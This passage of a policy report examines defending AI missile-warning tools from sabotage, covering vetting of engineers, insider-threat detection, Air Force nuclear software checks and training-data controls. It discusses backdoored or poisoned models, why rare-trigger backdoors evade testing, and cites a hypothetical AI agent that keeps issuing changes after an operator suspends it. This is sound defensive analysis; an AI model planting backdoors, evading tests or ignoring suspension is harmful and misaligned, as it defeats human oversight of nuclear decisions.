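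GAO's explanation for the earlier delays complicates the advice to use different suppliers. GAO blamed fragmented management, with eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. It also blamed an order to use the military's standard computers, which were poorly suited to missile warning and added nearly $3 million a year in programming work. Using several suppliers under one manager seems better than either fragmented management or a mandated standard computer. These sums come from an era of very different computers, so they can't be used to estimate the price of a second AI model, but they are a reason to distrust the first estimate.

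The time needed to compare the channels may matter more. The eight minutes NORAD took in 1979 would use up most of the ten or fewer that a president might have to decide. Having AI compare the channels would be faster, but they would then share a component again. The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking first whether changes in doctrine or organisation, or simpler technology, could achieve similar benefits with less risk. That seems right for a tool valued mainly for its speed, because a leader with more than ten minutes to decide would need it less.

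### When officers suspect tampering during a crisis

Suppose a warning aid's output repeatedly conflicts with the radar data during a crisis, or investigators arrest an engineer who worked on the aid. Finding out whether anyone altered the model could take months, but the officers who use it may have only an hour.

The safest first step is to stop relying on the AI's output while leaving the sensors running. Everyone who receives that output has to be told, including officials who see it only second-hand in a briefing. Someone also has to work out which earlier assessments drew on it, which is much easier if analysts have disclosed their use of AI all along. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a logistics system and sees a confirmation on the main screen, while a separate software agent continues to issue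 changes. The article argues that defence programmes should prove, under stress, that they can revoke an AI system's authority everywhere, and that people should be able to step in without proving what the machine intended. Officers should also be able to set a tool aside without proving sabotage.

They then need a backup. In June 1980 NORAD switched to a backup computer that, according to the Pentagon, used "completely different hardware and software". A backup that ran a copy of the same model would carry the same tampering. Just before the switch, on 6 June, NORAD's staff put the live system back into its 3 June configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Investigators should therefore study a suspect model on a separate system, even if that means waiting.

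Returning to an earlier version of the model is quick, but it works only if that version predates the tampering. A backdoor that arrived with the vendor's general model would be in every version the military has made from it, so going back one update would not remove it. Officials therefore need to choose in peacetime which saved version they would return to, and know who worked on it. An older model may also misjudge newer missiles. For the warning mission, a rule-based program that reviewers can read is probably a better last resort, even if it is less accurate.

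All of these steps take something away from officers when they need it most, which an enemy might want. Wehsener and colleagues warn that poisoned data can lead to paralysis as well as escalation, so an attacker could benefit from the mere suspicion of tampering. They also warn that commanders who lose confidence in their control and communications systems may feel more pressure to use their weapons before they lose them. Officers can withdraw the AI safely only if they still have, and know how to use, a warning system made up of direct displays, rule-based programs and phone lines to the radar stations. If they have let those skills lapse, they must choose between a tool that may be corrupted and no warning at all. They should then probably keep the tool running, but take no irreversible step until a source independent of it confirms the attack.

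The other side will be watching how a government responds to a false warning. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official would not rule it out. A government that has just lost confidence in its own warning should therefore avoid precautions that look like preparations to launch, and it may need to use a hotline to explain the precautions it does take.

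## Vetting and watching the people with access

Separate sensors limit the damage from a corrupted warning tool, but preventing the corruption is better. Nuclear states already use personnel reliability programmes to guard against sabotage of their weapons, and the United States publishes the rules for two of them. The Department of Defense runs one for the armed forces, and the Department of Energy runs the other for the laboratories and plants that build and maintain warheads.

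### How the two American programmes work

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, classifies positions by the holder's access and technical knowledge. "Critical" positions, such as those on missile crews, combine access to weapons or launch orders with the technical knowledge to misuse them. "Controlled" positions, such as those of crane operators and many guards, give access without that knowledge. Clerks and cooks on the same base need no certification. Commanders must keep the number of positions to the minimum the mission requires.

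A certifying official decides whether each candidate is reliable. The official confirms the candidate's security clearance, which must normally be based on an investigation completed in the last five years. Medical staff review the health records, and the official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. Military and civilian staff take drug tests, and some people with command-and-control duties also face random polygraph examinations. If an investigation is running late, the official may certify someone provisionally, but two provisionally certified people may not form a two-person team.

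Monitoring continues for as long as the person holds the job. The official must observe certified staff frequently. Staff must report their own problems and those of their colleagues, and they agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records. The manual's warning signs include debt, unexplained wealth, dishonesty, heavy drinking and unauthorised changes to information on a computer system. The last of these is close to a description of data poisoning.

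Suspension takes someone off nuclear duty without starting the process of decertifying them. It lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. If the official decides that the person no longer meets the standard, a more senior officer reviews the decision. Someone who loses certification can return if the cause has gone, but the head of their service or agency must approve, and they must repeat the whole screening. Returning after alcohol use disorder requires completed treatment, a year of aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

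The Energy Department's *Human Reliability Program*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers federal staff, contractors and subcontractors who work with nuclear explosives or have access to the most sensitive quantities of weapons material. Each person requalifies every year through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. Each year they also have an interview with a psychologist and at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test. Anyone off sick for five days in a row must see the programme's medical staff before resuming normal duties.

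A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must remove them from these duties at once and tell the programme's managers within 24 hours. Under the rules, removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut pay. If the department revokes someone's certification, that person can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and bring a lawyer. The judge must resolve any doubt in favour of security or safety rather than the individual. This standard is much harder to defend for someone who labels photographs than for someone who works on warheads.

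Neither set of rules is permanent. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating*, a rule from May 2026, would have made the regulation for its programme expire after five years unless the secretary renewed it. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim remains open, according to *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a note by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, its version of the Pentagon manual, now covers the Space Force, which operates the missile-warning satellites. Its stated purpose is to let officials judge people's reliability more efficiently.

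### Programmes in other countries

The Pentagon manual requires NATO allies whose personnel have access to American nuclear weapons to run an equivalent programme. This requirement does not cover American command-and-control systems, to which those allies have no access. Little is public about other countries' programmes. Britain publishes more about its general security clearances than about its nuclear reliability checks. Its most thorough clearance, Developed Vetting, includes a long interview and a review of the applicant's finances. Pakistani officials have described a reliability programme under the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the country's arsenal, with checks on finances, family and extremist sympathies, but outsiders have little way to verify their account. India has disclosed very little about its own checks.

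Schouten notes that not all nuclear powers follow the American model, and doubts that it would transfer easily because it depends on colleagues reporting each other's troubles. In a country with an authoritarian past or present, people may be reluctant to tell a supervisor that a colleague is in distress.

### What is known about people who turn

Much of the evidence on insiders is decades old, and a lot of it comes from outside the nuclear world. Schouten collects several of the main studies. Herbert Abrams reported in 1991 that service members whom the programme had certified were involved in one suicide, one murder-suicide and two murders in a single year at the Bangor submarine base. Four cases is troubling because the programme covered only about a thousand people there. The cases show that the programme could miss people in severe distress, but they are much weaker evidence of whether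 it would miss a patient saboteur.

Older research found that money was the main motive for insider crime. In 1990 Bruce Hoffman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, studied 62 insider crimes for the US Department of Energy, all from other industries. Financial gain motivated 85% of the insiders who worked with outsiders, 92% of those who worked with other insiders and 68% of those who acted alone. Most of the remaining lone offenders were emotionally disturbed, and some were angry with their employer.

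American spies changed over time, according to a Defense Department study that Schouten cites:

| Period | Share who spied for money alone |
|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 47% |
| 1980–1989 | 74% |
| 1990–2007 | 7% |

In the last of these periods, 57% spied because of divided loyalties and 22% because of disgruntlement. Vetting that looked mainly for debts would have suited the 1980s much better than the years that followed. The figures stop in 2007 and cover people who passed on secrets, so they are only a rough guide to who might sabotage an AI model today.

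The same study found that a life event, good or bad, in the previous six to eight months had triggered the spying in a third of cases. This supports the view that most insiders turn after they are hired. It also shows the limits of periodic background checks. A check every 60 months has an 8/60, or about 13%, chance of falling within a given eight-month period, and a yearly check has a two in three chance. Even then, the reviewer has to recognise what the event means, and someone who works alongside the person may be better able to do that.

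Colleagues often notice warning signs before an insider attack. A 2005 study by the US Secret Service and the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security group, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in critical industries and found that managers or co-workers had seen worrying behaviour beforehand in 97% of them. The researchers probably left out cases with too little information, since no whole number of cases out of 49 rounds to 97%. Hindsight inflates such figures, because people interviewed after a crime remember things that seemed trivial at the time. The study looked only at saboteurs, so it cannot show how many harmless employees behave in the same way.

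Still, the finding suggests that people often notice warning signs but fail to act on them. Schouten describes a survey by Alison Bell and colleagues that asked staff at a large energy organisation what would affect their decision to act on such signs. Seniority mattered, as did whether people trusted the process to be confidential and understood how to use it. The main obstacles were doubts about reading the behaviour correctly and not knowing what to do next. Training and a clear, confidential channel address both, and cost far less than polygraphs.

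Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents online. In November 2024 a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, and that some had deliberately not reported everything they knew. He had received his clearance even though local police had earlier refused him a firearms licence because of remarks he made at school. Like many people who maintain AI systems, Teixeira had wide access so that he could keep the machines running, though his work did not require him to read what was on them.

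Screening at hiring still matters for people whom nobody meets in person. SecurityInfoWatch's trade article *From Malicious to Manipulated* discusses North Koreans who got IT jobs at US companies under false identities and sent the proceeds home. These workers were planted from outside rather than turning against their employers after being hired, so a proper identity check at hiring would have been the right defence. A data-labelling contractor that hires remotely has the same weakness.

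### Which AI staff to cover

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, find "no meaningful interplay" between AI and traditional personnel security. They are concerned with AI systems that behave like insiders, but the gap also affects human staff. Neither American programme mentions data labellers or machine-learning engineers.

The rules could cover some of them. The Pentagon manual already treats people who prepare nuclear targeting materials as critical, even though they may never touch a weapon. It also covers anyone who could impair a part of the command-and-control system that is nearly a single point of failure. A model that merges satellite and radar data before an officer sees either would be such a part. The Energy Department's programme covers people who know the weaknesses in the protection of nuclear shipments, which sets a precedent for vetting people because of what they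 know. An engineer who could tell an outsider how a company filters its training data is in a similar position.

The Energy Department defines access by closeness to nuclear material, so an engineer working on an AI model in another city doesn't count as having it. Managers can nominate other posts for vetting if they could significantly affect national security, with approval from above. They must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the vetting unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. This seems the right principle for AI, because fewer engineers need the full programme if none of them can change a model without a competent colleague's approval.

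Vetting excludes some capable engineers, which is a reason to limit how many people need access. The Pentagon manual disqualifies anyone who has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks, whereas the Energy Department requires five years without hallucinogens or flashbacks. An engineer who took LSD once as a student could qualify to work on a warhead at a laboratory but not to serve in a missile unit. Many good machine-learning engineers are also foreign nationals, who cannot normally hold an American clearance. Schouten cites a 2008 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory group, that described a nuclear workforce losing programmers to private companies.

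Spreading the vetting too widely could also weaken it. Schouten warns that staff shortages tempt managers to accept people they would otherwise turn away. His example is Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist whose poor work and extremist views were well known. The army promoted him and sent him to Fort Hood because it was short of psychiatrists, and he killed 13 people there.

The reviewing workload grows with the number of people who have access. If each person's yearly review took a total of two working days of staff time, covering 50 engineers would take 100 days a year, while covering 2,000 vendor employees would take 4,000, or about 18 people working full time.

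Employees would also lose privacy. Officials may see the health records of military personnel without their permission, but civilians and contractors have to authorise it, and an engineer whose job depends on signing has little choice. People may also avoid treatment if they think it will end their career. The Pentagon manual reduces this risk in one instance, by letting medical staff recommend suspension for a victim of sexual assault without revealing the reason. Keeping these files also creates a security risk. In 2015 hackers stole the records of about 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, including material from background checks. Schouten points out that an adversary could use such records to find and pressure people with clearances.

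Based on the table, the line could be drawn by asking whether one person, acting alone and probably unnoticed, could change what officers see about a possible nuclear attack.

| Group | Checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and administrators who can change a missile warning model alone | Full reliability programme | Their change could reach a president within minutes |
| People who label scarce real data, such as records of test launches | Clearance, and a second labeller working independently | A few altered records could matter a great deal |
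| Engineers who fine-tune or connect nuclear-adjacent tools | Clearance, counterintelligence interview, reporting of foreign contacts and money trouble, monitoring of work accounts | Analysts usually have time to check the original reports |
| Vendor staff who can alter the version of a model built for the government | The same checks, as a term of the contract | The military cannot order a company's employees to take part |
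| Other vendor staff and ordinary labellers | Proof of identity, then checks on their work | There are too many of them, and few have much influence alone |

The engineers in the middle rows would not take drug tests or undergo yearly medical assessments. Those checks suit people who must be alert and steady around a weapon, but they are much less useful for detecting a sober, solvent and healthy engineer with divided loyalties. The counterintelligence interview addresses that threat more directly, although the evidence that any of these checks would catch a careful saboteur is weak.

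The scheme is a poor fit for chief executives and for the people who train a vendor's general model. A chief executive has no supervisor to carry out a yearly review, and Bell's survey suggests that seniority affects whether staff speak up, so staff reports about the chief executive would have to go directly to the company's board. Some of the people who train a general model could plant a backdoor that ends up in a warning tool, which would put them in the top row by the test above. But they may be numerous and work for a company whose main customers are civilian. It seems more realistic to keep general commercial models out of missile warning than to put their makers through a nuclear vetting programme.

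### Using AI to find insiders

Security officials hope that AI can do some of the watching. MeriTalk reports that the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is using AI to spot insider risks earlier, with a human in the loop. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, gathered the views of 15 experts from US national laboratories. Many of them gave insider detection high priority because badge records and cameras have serious limits. They cited the 2014 sabotage of the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium, when someone drained the turbine's lubricating oil. They were less sure about language models, and one saw "no clear use case" for them at this point.

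The fullest treatment of the subject is a study by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which it published in May 2026. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, reviewed existing research and judged the tools against a US government framework for managing AI risk. They did not test the tools themselves. They describe six types:

- tools that verify identities and documents
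- tools that score people's background records for risk
- tools that learn a person's normal behaviour and flag departures from it
- tools that detect tiredness or intoxication
- tools that control entry and patrol a site
- tools that look for discrepancies in the accounts of nuclear material

Identity verification is probably the most ready, since it builds on established commercial products, and it is the type that would help against false identities. Behaviour monitoring needs more equipment and many more policy decisions, but it matters most for engineers who become threats after being hired.

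The main difficulty is that known insider cases are extremely rare, so developers have little to train on and almost nothing to test against. Baweja and colleagues say this forces developers to use substitute measures, which may not reflect performance in real use. Suppose a tool flagged all five known saboteurs in a test. We could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would catch at least 55% of such people, because a tool with a 55% detection rate would still catch all five about once in 20 tries.

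INSA, a US association of intelligence and security contractors, quotes a survey in which 83% of organisations reported at least one insider attack in the past year. Data on sabotage could still be scarce, because INSA's definition of insider threats includes accidents and stolen credentials. Records of accidents such as misdirected emails would not teach a model to recognise sabotage.

False accusations follow directly from the rarity of real saboteurs. Take a company with 2,000 people who have access, one of whom is a saboteur. Suppose that in a year the tool flags 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would be expected to flag

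0.9 saboteurs and 1,999 × 0.01 ≈ 20 innocent people

so the chance that a flagged person is the saboteur is 0.9 ÷ 20.9, or about 4%. To make it an even bet, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2,200. These figures are invented, and 1% may be optimistic for AI researchers, who run strange experiments at odd hours and move large amounts of data as part of their normal work.

Twenty discreet conversations a year might be acceptable, but twenty suspensions would not be, and the pressure to act on a flag would be strongest where the stakes are highest. Baweja and colleagues warn that a false positive can damage a person's reputation and employment, and that users may rely on the tool too much. They want operators to be able to explain every decision that affects someone's livelihood, which is difficult when the reasons for a flag are unavailable. A flag should therefore start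 an inquiry by a person who can look at other evidence, and should never be enough to remove a certification. The Energy Department's rule that temporary removal is not itself a reason to cut pay would also be worth copying.

Such tools also gather health, financial and disciplinary records in one place. Baweja and colleagues note that a model can reproduce passages of its training data in its answers, which here could include personnel files. Schouten adds that monitoring keystrokes and online behaviour will fail without managers and co-workers who feel responsible for security. But he says the US government's insider threat programme probably stopped Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant who was planning mass violence. Prosecutors accused Hasson of using his work computers to plan it.

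Monitoring what AI staff do to the model is likely to be fairer and more useful than scoring their personalities. If a system flags an unexplained change to a dataset, a reviewer can examine the change and an innocent engineer can explain it.

The people who run the monitoring also have access. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist who worked with the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Prosecutors accused him of copying classified information by hand and offering it to a friendly foreign government because he disagreed with the Trump administration. People who maintain insider-threat detection tools for a warning system can switch off the tools' alerts or learn how to avoid them, so they should go through the same vetting as the engineers who can change the warning model.

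## Checking software under the existing rules for nuclear weapons

Vetting will miss some saboteurs, so someone also has to check what the engineers produce. The US Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual last changed in August 2022, sets rules for checking the software that controls nuclear weapons. The manual never mentions AI, but its assumption that a developer may have planted something harmful on purpose also suits AI.

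### The four surety standards

Nuclear surety is the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. The software manual is based on four Pentagon standards, which call for "positive measures" (procedures, safeguards and design features) to:

1. prevent a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield, which the manual puts at the equivalent of four pounds of TNT
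2. prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper authority
3. prevent anyone from doing so inadvertently
4. keep the weapons adequately secure

According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the surety standards had not changed in substance since 1960. In December 2024 *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (Department of Defense, 2024) rewrote the fourth standard, which now aims to prevent unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means" that could lead to the loss, arming or launch of a weapon. The new wording takes effect only when the Pentagon and the services have revised their manuals. In January 2026 the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) still cited the Department of Defense's implementing manual (2014), last changed in 2021,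 so the old wording probably still governs Air Force software.

Neither version deals with false warnings. If someone tampered with a warning tool and its false warning led a president to order a strike, the order would still come from the proper authority, and the launch would not violate any of the four standards.

### Two levels of independent checking

The manual centers on what it calls critical signals. These are the actions or messages that help ready a weapon for use, such as arm and launch commands, and the safing command, which returns it to a safe state. Software is "nuclear critical" if it can affect these signals or block a safing command.

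The programme office that acquires a weapon system appoints one organisation to write the software. If the Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch requires it, the office also appoints a separate organisation to verify the software. The two cannot belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, their chains of management may meet only at the level of a major command or agency head. The developer may not hire a former verifier onto the same programme for at least three years. Verifiers sign non-disclosure agreements and do not tell the developer how they test, so a developer who wanted to hide something would have to guess where the verifiers will look. Even their fault reports should not reveal which procedure found the fault.

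The manual has two levels of independent analysis. A Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) checks that the software does what its safety requirements specify, and assumes that any faults are accidental. A Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) also checks that the software does nothing else. Its team looks for sabotage, using requirements and procedures it developed itself. The team must also protect its own work from sabotage, for instance by storing code and tools in a system that records each change so that whoever made it cannot later deny it.

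Both should end with the verifiers rebuilding the program from its source code, using tools they obtained independently, and comparing the result bit by bit with the version the developer delivered. If they find what looks like deliberate sabotage, they must report it directly to the safety branch.

| Check | Software it typically applies to | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| NSCCA | Software that starts, alters or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that does | Independent verifiers |
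| NSATE | Software that passes on targeting data or critical signals, some navigation software, and equipment that tests weapon components | Independent verifiers |
| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Updates that leave nuclear critical code unchanged but might still affect it | Usually the developer |

The rules on navigation are particularly relevant to missile warning. If a weapon system works out its position from two independent sources that rely on different physical phenomena, such as radar and sensors that track the system's own motion, the sources may not need an NSATE. But the software that combines them would most likely need an NSCCA, so the strictest check falls on the one component that could defeat both sources. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single attack warning could also defeat both of its sources, so it should get the same check.

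The system has weak points. The programme office chooses both organisations, although the safety branch must approve the verifiers, so a senior insider in that office would be harder to stop than a programmer. The Air Force also does not certify compilers, the tools that turn source code into a running program. Instead, developers are supposed to buy them without the supplier learning that they are for nuclear weapons. An agency could buy a general AI model the same way, which would make it harder for the vendor to tailor a backdoor to nuclear use, but this would not work for a version the vendor builds specially for the government.

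### Keeping the approved version intact

A saboteur could also replace the software after the verifiers have approved it. The manual therefore requires encryption, digital signatures or similar protection for critical software that travels outside the weapon system's control. Developers may also use write-once discs, but they must record everything in a single session on a fresh disc and close the disc so that nobody can add to it. They must then compare the copy with the original using a different program from the one that wrote the disc, presumably because a corrupted disc-writing program could falsely report a match.

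When the software loads, the system must treat loading as failed until it receives confirmation, and must tell the crew the result. If it detects an unauthorised change while the software is running, it must return to a safe state and stop all critical signals. The manual can require this because it classes a weapon's failure to launch as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem. A warning system has no equivalent safe state. If it shut down whenever it detected an unauthorised change, an enemy could disable it by making a harmless one.

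Software also must not be able to modify its own instructions or those of another program. Any change to nuclear critical code requires the code to be certified again, and if the change requires an NSCCA, the verifiers must also analyse every component that exchanges data with the modified software. For smaller updates, the developer repeats the tests showing that critical signals operate only with authorisation and that safing commands always work. The safety branch can order a fuller analysis if it thinks many small changes have added up to a larger one. The manual also bars continuous delivery for nuclear critical software, because this common commercial practice of releasing frequent updates after automated tests would bypass the independent verifiers.

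Every critical signal must begin with human intent, the manual's term for a deliberate act by an authorised person. Designers should avoid systems that ready a weapon unless someone intervenes. The software must require two distinct human confirmations before the final launch or release command, but must let a person cancel earlier commands with a single action.

### A missile-warning classifier under these rules

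Suppose the Air Force applied the manual to a neural network that labels infrared detections as "launch" or "not launch". The network has two million weights, and a short C program runs it. Reviewers could check the program in the usual way, but the weights are harder to check. The manual counts parameters and data files as software if they affect how a weapon system operates, so the weights would be software too.

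| Rule | Could the classifier meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verifiers who keep their tests secret | Yes | The rule concerns organisations and works for any product |
| Write-once discs and digital signatures | Yes | The weights are a file like any other |
| Integrity checks when loading and running | Yes, with changes | Officers need a backup source of warning if the check fails |
| No self-modification | Yes, if the weights are frozen | A model that kept learning from live data would break the rule |
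| Human intent | Yes, if it only informs officers | It must not ready weapons by itself |
| No unused code | Only on paper | The usual test would reveal nothing about the weights |
| Rebuilding the software and comparing it | Perhaps | Verifiers would have to repeat the training exactly |
| Requirements traced to the smallest unit of code | No | No single weight implements a requirement |
| Retesting based on which parts changed | No | Retraining can shift nearly every weight |
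| Source code that reviewers can read | No | The weights are numbers without individual meaning |
| Evidence that the software does nothing unintended | No | Nobody can list everything the network might do |

The rule against unused code may not help testers find a backdoor in a neural network. The manual prefers that testers record which lines of a program run during tests, because a line that never runs may hide something. In a rule-based program, a logic bomb might show up as a few lines that no ordinary test reaches. But a simple neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one test picture could run every line of a classifier. The classifier would then pass this check whether or not it contained a backdoor.

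To rebuild the classifier, the verifiers would need the training data, the training program, the random starting values and the order of the examples. They might reproduce a small network's weights exactly on identical hardware, but for large models trained across many chips, small rounding differences usually make an exact match impractical. Even an exact match would show only that the weights came from the data. If a labeller had poisoned that data, the rebuilt classifier would contain the same backdoor.

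The manual also expects developers to trace each safety requirement down to the smallest unit of code, typically a single function. In a rule-based program, an engineer can point to the function that reports any heat source above a set brightness for a set time. Developers turn to machine learning partly because they cannot write down everything that distinguishes a launch from sunlight on clouds. They could instead set and test a statistical requirement, such as missing no more than one simulated launch in 1,000, but they could not point to the weights responsible for meeting it.

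The hardest requirement is the NSCCA's search for anything the software should not do. Ordinary programs cannot meet it through testing alone either, as Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, explains. A program with four variables, each with 2³² possible values, has

2³² × 2³² × 2³² × 2³² = 2¹²⁸

possible combinations. Testing 1,000 of them a second would take about 10²⁸ years. A small infrared picture of 64 × 64 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ = 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible versions.

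Reviewers can also read ordinary code, and if the programmers wrote it to allow this, they can prove mathematically that it never enters a dangerous state. Epifanovskaya wants all nuclear weapons software written to allow such proofs. But with neural networks, researchers can prove narrow facts about small ones, such as that a slight change in brightness will not change the label a network gives a particular picture. To prove that a network never misses a launch, they would need a mathematical definition of a launch.

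She also describes how the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 could detect a typical testing environment and stay inactive there. She warns that malware in a weapon could do the same, and recommends making test weapons nearly identical to real ones. This would also help with a classifier, but a backdoor triggered only by a rare input would stay hidden even on identical equipment, and existing ways of finding backdoors do not give the assurance an NSCCA requires.

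According to the manual, running software is more likely than inspecting it to reveal odd behaviour in complex systems. A programme office can also ask for a deviation from a rule it cannot meet, so failing some of these checks would not automatically disqualify the classifier. Heavy testing might be a fair substitute for reading the code when the concern is honest mistakes, but it is much weaker against someone who built the model and can guess what the tests will look like.

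A companion manual on weapon design takes a different approach, which may suit AI better. As amended by the Department of the Air Force (2023), it requires the chance of an inadvertent programmed launch to be below one in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime. Nobody could demonstrate this by testing, since it would take about three trillion trials without a failure, or 95 years at 1,000 trials a second. But three independent safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 times would together bring the chance down to one in a trillion. The manual also requires that no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts can result in a launch.

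That last rule is probably the most useful one to apply to missile warning. It would require that no two people acting wrongly could produce a convincing false warning of an attack. A classifier that merged all the sensor data would break this rule, but one that read only the infrared data could be part of a system that met it.

### Whether the rules cover warning AI

The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. Missile warning comes before any of these steps. It helps shape the human decision from which critical signals begin.

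The closest precedent in the manual is software for planning aircraft missions, which needs no nuclear safety certification because a person enters the targeting data into the weapon system and so supplies the human intent. By the same reasoning, a tool that advises a president would fall outside the rules because a human decides what to do with its advice. That reasoning makes sense when crews have time to check what they enter, but it is much less reassuring when a president has a few minutes to respond to a warning that only specialists can check.

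The Pentagon and the Department of the Air Force also both define a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and its means of delivery, plus the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures and personnel. This definition does not naturally include warning satellites. *AFNWC celebrates 20 years of innovation, integration* (Malone, 2026) reports that the Air Force designated NC3 as a weapon system, the AN/USQ-225. But a separate directorate oversees it, and the designation does not by itself bring warning software under the surety rules. The Space Force must follow the software manual until it publishes its own, so the manual applies to the people who operate the warning satellites, though probably not to their warning software.

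The word "monitor" could arguably cover a decision support tool that displayed the condition of US missiles, since the tool would receive data about weapons. However, the manual treats software that only receives status reports as non-critical, provided it cannot send anything back. The Air Force would probably test the connection but not put the whole tool through an NSCCA. An AI that sent commands to ready missiles when it detected an attack would clearly fall under the manual and would violate the rules on human intent.

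Maintenance tools are another borderline case. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the Air Force is looking for an AI agent to gather data on the missiles from roughly 60 disconnected systems. Officials say AI will have no role in launching the missiles. An agent that only finds records seems to fall outside the manual. If technicians used the agent to decide whether a critical component worked before installing it, the agent would be doing the job of test software that normally needs an NSATE.

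AI used for early warning is still subject to other rules, some of them secret. The Pentagon's surety instruction refers readers to a classified directive on the safety and security of nuclear command and control, so outsiders cannot tell whether that directive requires anything like a nuclear safety cross-check analysis (NSCCA) for a warning model. The Pentagon's operational test director also reviews and reports on tests of how well nuclear command and control systems would survive in realistic combat conditions.

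A Pentagon-wide software instruction took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and have a person approve any AI-written change that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also record which models and major datasets they used to generate or test software. These rules mainly address AI that writes software. They would help reviewers trace code that a chatbot wrote for a warning system, but would not let them read the weights of a warning classifier. Congress has separately told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, according to Ferraro's *CMMC for AI*.

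The instruction also covers national security systems and directs Pentagon organisations to use automated continuous delivery, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. The nuclear manual's ban on continuous delivery is more specific, so it probably still holds for nuclear critical software. The ban would not apply to a warning classifier that the manual does not cover, so the classifier's developers could release new versions without independent verifiers examining each one.

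### The exemption for commercial software

An agency that wanted to use a commercial model might try to rely on the manual's exemption for software that has been on the market for at least five years, "possibly as different versions or releases". The software needs an ordinary commercial or open-source licence, and the agency has to use it as its makers intended. The programme office should explain why it is suitable.

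The exemption applies only to software for "essential facility systems", which serve the buildings where crews maintain and store weapons. It does not cover software that handles critical signals. For that software, developers may use commercial or open-source products only if the source code is available and they have fully reviewed it. Established real-time operating systems, which schedule a computer's tasks to tight deadlines, are an exception, but they must have been on sale for at least five years and have averaged fewer than two updates a year to the core of the scheduler. AI companies often release several new models in a year.

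The five-year rule would also be a poor test for AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it could meet the rule in November 2027 if the Air Force counted all its versions as one product. Successive versions of an ordinary program usually share much of their code, so years of use give some evidence about the latest one. A new AI model may share little more than a name with the previous one, because training can set all of its weights afresh. If the Air Force extends the exemption to AI, it should count the years from the release of the specific weights it intends to use.

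### The unfinished rewrite

The Air Force began rewriting the software manual in June 2025. Over 80 specialists from the Air Force, industry and other government bodies worked on it for three days, according to Segura in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. The stated aims were to keep up with new technology, cybersecurity requirements and changing Pentagon standards, and to give weapons programmes more flexibility. The announcement did not mention AI.

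Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) said the Air Force expected to publish the new manual later that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2020 edition with its 2022 changes, and no newer edition appears to be public, so it is unknown whether the draft covers AI. A manual that covered AI would need to settle whether a model's weights count as source code. If they do, verifiers would have to reject nearly any neural network in nuclear critical software unless the safety branch granted a deviation. If they do not, the manual would need to provide another way to check them for sabotage.

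## Controlling changes to training data, model weights and updates

Reviewers cannot read a neural network's weights to see whether someone has sabotaged them, but an agency can control and record each step that shapes them. The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. In March 2026 agencies from eight countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which also covers bought-in models and software. Both guides address organisations in general, and some of their advice does little against an insider.

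### Recording where data came from

The NSA advises developers to digitally sign each dataset when it arrives, and advises anyone who later revises it to sign the revision. To sign a file, software combines its checksum with a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

The signatures go into a ledger that accepts additions but no deletions. Such ledgers usually include in each entry the checksum of the one before:

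hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

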